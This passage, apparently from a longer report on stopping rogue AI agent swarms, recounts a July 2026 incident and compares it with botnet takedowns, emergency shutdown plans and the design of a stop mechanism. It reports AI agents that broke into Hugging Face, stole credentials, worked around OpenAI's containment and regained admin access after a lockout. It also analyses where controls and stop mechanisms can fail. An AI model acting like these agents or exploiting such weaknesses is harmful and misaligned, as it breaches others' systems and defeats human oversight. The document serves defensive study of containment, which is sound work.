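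The sudden stop on 12 July had a much larger effect, although nobody seems to have planned it as a response. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process probably ended the agents' programs. The stop halted every main coordinator of the attack that they had identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The incident doesn't show how much the loss of the coordinators mattered, because many ordinary agents stopped too and the attack had produced nothing useful for tricking the grader.

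When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials on 13 July, one agent posted on the board that a token no longer worked. Another thought the error meant the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. The lockout protected Hugging Face, but the remaining agents could still run on OpenAI's machines. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package service.

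OpenAI's containment the next day was much broader than its attempt two weeks earlier. Its responders stopped the tests, ended six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked outgoing network traffic from the research environment and later removed the package service from it. Over the following days, OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, the stored numbers needed to run it.

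All four conditions held for most of these agents from the start. They needed OpenAI's machines and model, could not easily replace them, and OpenAI controlled both. About 95% of them used a research model that had no customers. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, and withdrawing that model completely would have cut off paying users. Even so, containment did not begin until twelve days after the new board appeared, because nobody had recognised the agents as a threat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several earlier signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have triggered an earlier response. For example, its on-call staff knew about the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its importance.

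Outside reviewers have checked the attack more thoroughly than the response to it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their agreed questions also didn't cover whether the containment worked, so the evidence that it did comes from OpenAI.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its responders rebuilt the affected machines, revoked credentials and tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models. Their dependence on commercial providers became a problem when the providers' safety filters, which couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, blocked the requests. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own machines. Open-weight models are the hardest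 to take away from harmful agents, but one was also the most dependable tool for the defence in this incident.

### How long botnet takedowns lasted

The closest evidence on stopping programs that run on many machines comes from botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. Police and companies have disrupted several large botnets, and the results over the following months are well known.

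TrickBot's operators controlled it through central servers. In October 2020, Microsoft obtained a court order and worked with network companies around the world to disable those servers. It announced that it had eliminated 120 of the 128 it had identified, including replacements that the operators had brought online during the operation. By January 2021, security researchers were reporting new TrickBot campaigns.

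Police from eight countries went further against Emotet in January 2021, taking over its servers and redirecting infected computers to machines under police control. In April, they used that connection to deliver an update that uninstalled Emotet. It returned in November, ten months after the takedown, when its operators began installing it on computers already infected with TrickBot, a botnet that had survived its own takedown.

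The GameOver Zeus botnet's peer-to-peer network had no central server that responders could seize, because infected computers passed commands to each other. In June 2014, an international group of police forces and security companies redirected the connections between these computers and took over the botnet's backup channel at the same time. The original network did not recover. A new variant appeared within six weeks, but without the peer-to-peer design.

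*P2PWNED* (Rossow et al., 2013) examined eleven active peer-to-peer botnets, some with more than a million infected machines. It found that many were far more resilient than centralised botnets because they had no single point of failure. However, a newcomer can join such a network, find out which machines belong to it and give them false information about their neighbours. The GameOver Zeus takedown exploited a weakness of this kind. A leaderless design can therefore make a population harder to stop, but it doesn't make stopping it impossible.

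Criminal organisations can also reorganise. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) used Dutch police data on cannabis growing to simulate the removal of key people. The simulated networks found replacements and sometimes became more efficient, but the search for replacements also exposed them more, which gave the police new openings. The study recommends intervening early, before a network has had time to organise. Because these recoveries were simulated, they are weaker evidence than the botnets' actual returns.

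These takedowns were all worth doing. Ten months without Emotet spared many victims and gave owners time to clean their machines. But a responder should plan for the agents' return, and use the pause to remove whatever would make it possible.

### Where botnets are a poor guide

A bot is usually a small program that the machine's owner may never notice. A capable language model needs far more memory and computing power, so fewer machines can run one, and their owners are more likely to notice the load. This should make open-weight agents easier to find than bots. Agents that call a stolen model account don't create this load, because the model runs on the provider's machines.

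An ordinary bot has little to do once it loses contact with its controller, but an agent already has its task and can plan further steps by itself. Cutting off an agent's messages may therefore isolate it without stopping it. False messages may also work less well against agents than against simple programs. The agents in the July incident had trouble with impersonation on their board and eventually developed a way to sign their messages.

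The recovery times are also a poor guide because people rebuilt the botnets, over weeks or months, to keep making money from them. The July agents built a new message board within a day without human help, but that was much easier than finding new machines to run on. A population of agents that nobody profits from might recover more slowly than Emotet, or not at all. There is no documented takedown of replicating AI agents to check this against.

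### Two plans for an emergency

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) starts from the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots that AI systems need to keep running, and proposes two kinds of response. Automatic circuit breakers would handle accidents, such as agents that trigger one another faster than people can intervene, by disconnecting systems quickly and allowing a quick restart. If an AI system deliberately resisted control, authorities would take increasingly severe steps and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

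The mildest measures are confined to one data centre. More severe ones shut down cloud regions or parts of the network, and the most severe cut off power and other critical infrastructure. As a rule of thumb, responders should use a measure only if the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measure would. The most severe measures therefore make sense only against an existential threat, since Gruetzemacher expects them to disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

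He also doubts the plan's reach, because a capable system may have spread to consumer devices that authorities can't easily target, and surviving copies may restart when the power or network returns. He acknowledges that the framework leaves out detection and international coordination, and that the distinction between its two kinds of response needs more work.

The July incident came after Gruetzemacher's paper and was much less severe than the catastrophes it covers, but it illustrates that last problem. He gives unplanned coordination among agents as an example of an accident, yet these agents also deliberately worked around OpenAI's controls. OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July resembled a circuit breaker, with a short stop, some repairs and a restart. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started.

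*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) mainly covers a planned halt that governments agree on in advance, but an appendix deals with emergencies. There, Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing the machines that run the dangerous system, using identity checks at cloud and payment companies to slow its spread, and then shutting the machines down. The shutdown would be relatively straightforward in data centres. For a system spread over personal computers, they aren't sure that a shutdown is technically possible, and they warn that even tracing it may be "effectively impossible". They mention shutting down parts of the electrical grid, but only as a subject for further research.

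They also judge data-centre controls to be ready for use, while tools for monitoring or restricting consumer computers lack even working prototypes.

The two papers differ mainly on how to prepare for emergencies. Barnett and colleagues would keep AI within authorities' reach by tracking chips, moving computing into registered data centres and limiting the release of powerful open-weight models. This would give responders more control and make replacement harder, but they admit that it would also greatly expand government authority. A strict limit on open models could also have denied Hugging Face the model it used for its defence. Gruetzemacher puts more weight on reserves of food, medicine and power, which would reduce the harm from a shutdown and so make leaders more willing to order one, but would not help find the agents. Neither paper tests its measures, so both are best read as lists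 of what a responder would need.

### A warning about the next swarm

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that the next such swarm could be much harder to stop. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, he wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

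This scenario is a forecast for March to September 2027. IBTimes UK reports that unnamed cybersecurity experts doubt it because the internet is fragmented and an AI botnet would need a lot of resources. The resource objection is a good one if agents have to carry their own model from machine to machine, but weaker if they steal access to a model, though the provider could then cut them off. The July agents broke into systems and worked together, but they did so while running on OpenAI's computers. We don't yet know whether such a swarm could keep running on machines it had captured.

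A botnet could do serious damage without taking over the whole internet, because banks and airlines rely on a small number of cloud and communications companies. But false alarms would also do harm. In November 2026, outages at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase led to speculation about rogue AI, but the organisations themselves traced them to a capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. Shutting down data centres in response would only have added to the disruption.

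### When resilience gets in the way

Protecting a useful system from accidents often removes ways to stop it on purpose. A responder could originally halt the research service by cutting off its orchestrator, provider, key or notes store. If the operator adds a second provider with its own key, keeps a copy of the notes store and lets the workers elect a new leader, none of those four cuts is enough on its own. To cut off the agents' model, a responder now has to block both providers before the agents can make use of switching from one to the other.

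The emergency plans contain the same tension. Barnett and colleagues propose concentrating AI computing in fewer, registered data centres, although an engineer worried about fires or power cuts would prefer to spread it out. Gruetzemacher recommends a more redundant power supply to protect the public, but also lists power among the things responders may have to cut.

However, redundant components don't always make agents harder to stop. If the operator can block both providers with one command, the second protects against outages without hindering a responder. Redundancy becomes a problem when the responder can't shut off the spares, or when the agents can get new ones themselves. An operator can therefore build in redundancy without giving the agents the authority to add components.

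A more general answer is to separate the system that can stop the agents from the one that runs their normal work. In the leases described earlier, the orchestrator renews the workers' permission to run, so a misled orchestrator can keep misled workers running. The operator could instead give this job to a separate permission server that handles no tasks and accepts no messages from agents. The server would renew each machine's permission every ten minutes, and a machine that didn't receive a renewal would end its agents' programs. The responder would then need to stop only the renewals, however many providers and leaders the service had.

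Gruetzemacher wants such mechanisms to fail safe, so a broken breaker should disconnect the system instead of letting it run. The permission server would then be a new single point of failure, because any interruption to it would stop the agents. Adding a spare server has the same drawback as the spare valve in the NASA handbook, because a machine that accepts permission from either server keeps running if one of them fails to carry out the order to stop.

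Three servers can avoid this if each machine needs permission from any two. Assume each server is unavailable 0.1% of the time, has a 1% chance of ignoring an order to stop, and fails independently of the others.

| | One server | Two of three servers |
|---|---|---|
| Useful work lost in a year | 8.8 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| Chance that an order to stop fails | 1% | 0.03% |

Both figures improve, so in this case reliability and the power to stop don't conflict. The result depends on independence, as it does for any vote. OpenAI similarly concluded from July that security controls should be independent of each other because agents may attack the controls.

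A stop mechanism is also an attractive target for human attackers. Anyone who took control of two of the three servers could shut down a useful service or keep a harmful one running. The operator could put different people in charge of the servers, but those people would then need to be reachable at night and agree quickly. Gruetzemacher suggests that restarting power plants after an emergency should require two people who authenticate themselves in person. The same rule would suit a restart of dangerous agents, because a delay usually does less harm than a mistake.

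These arrangements work only on machines whose owners have installed them. Agents that have copied themselves to other people's computers can run without permission from the operator's servers, so the operator has to be able to stop them before they leave its own machines.
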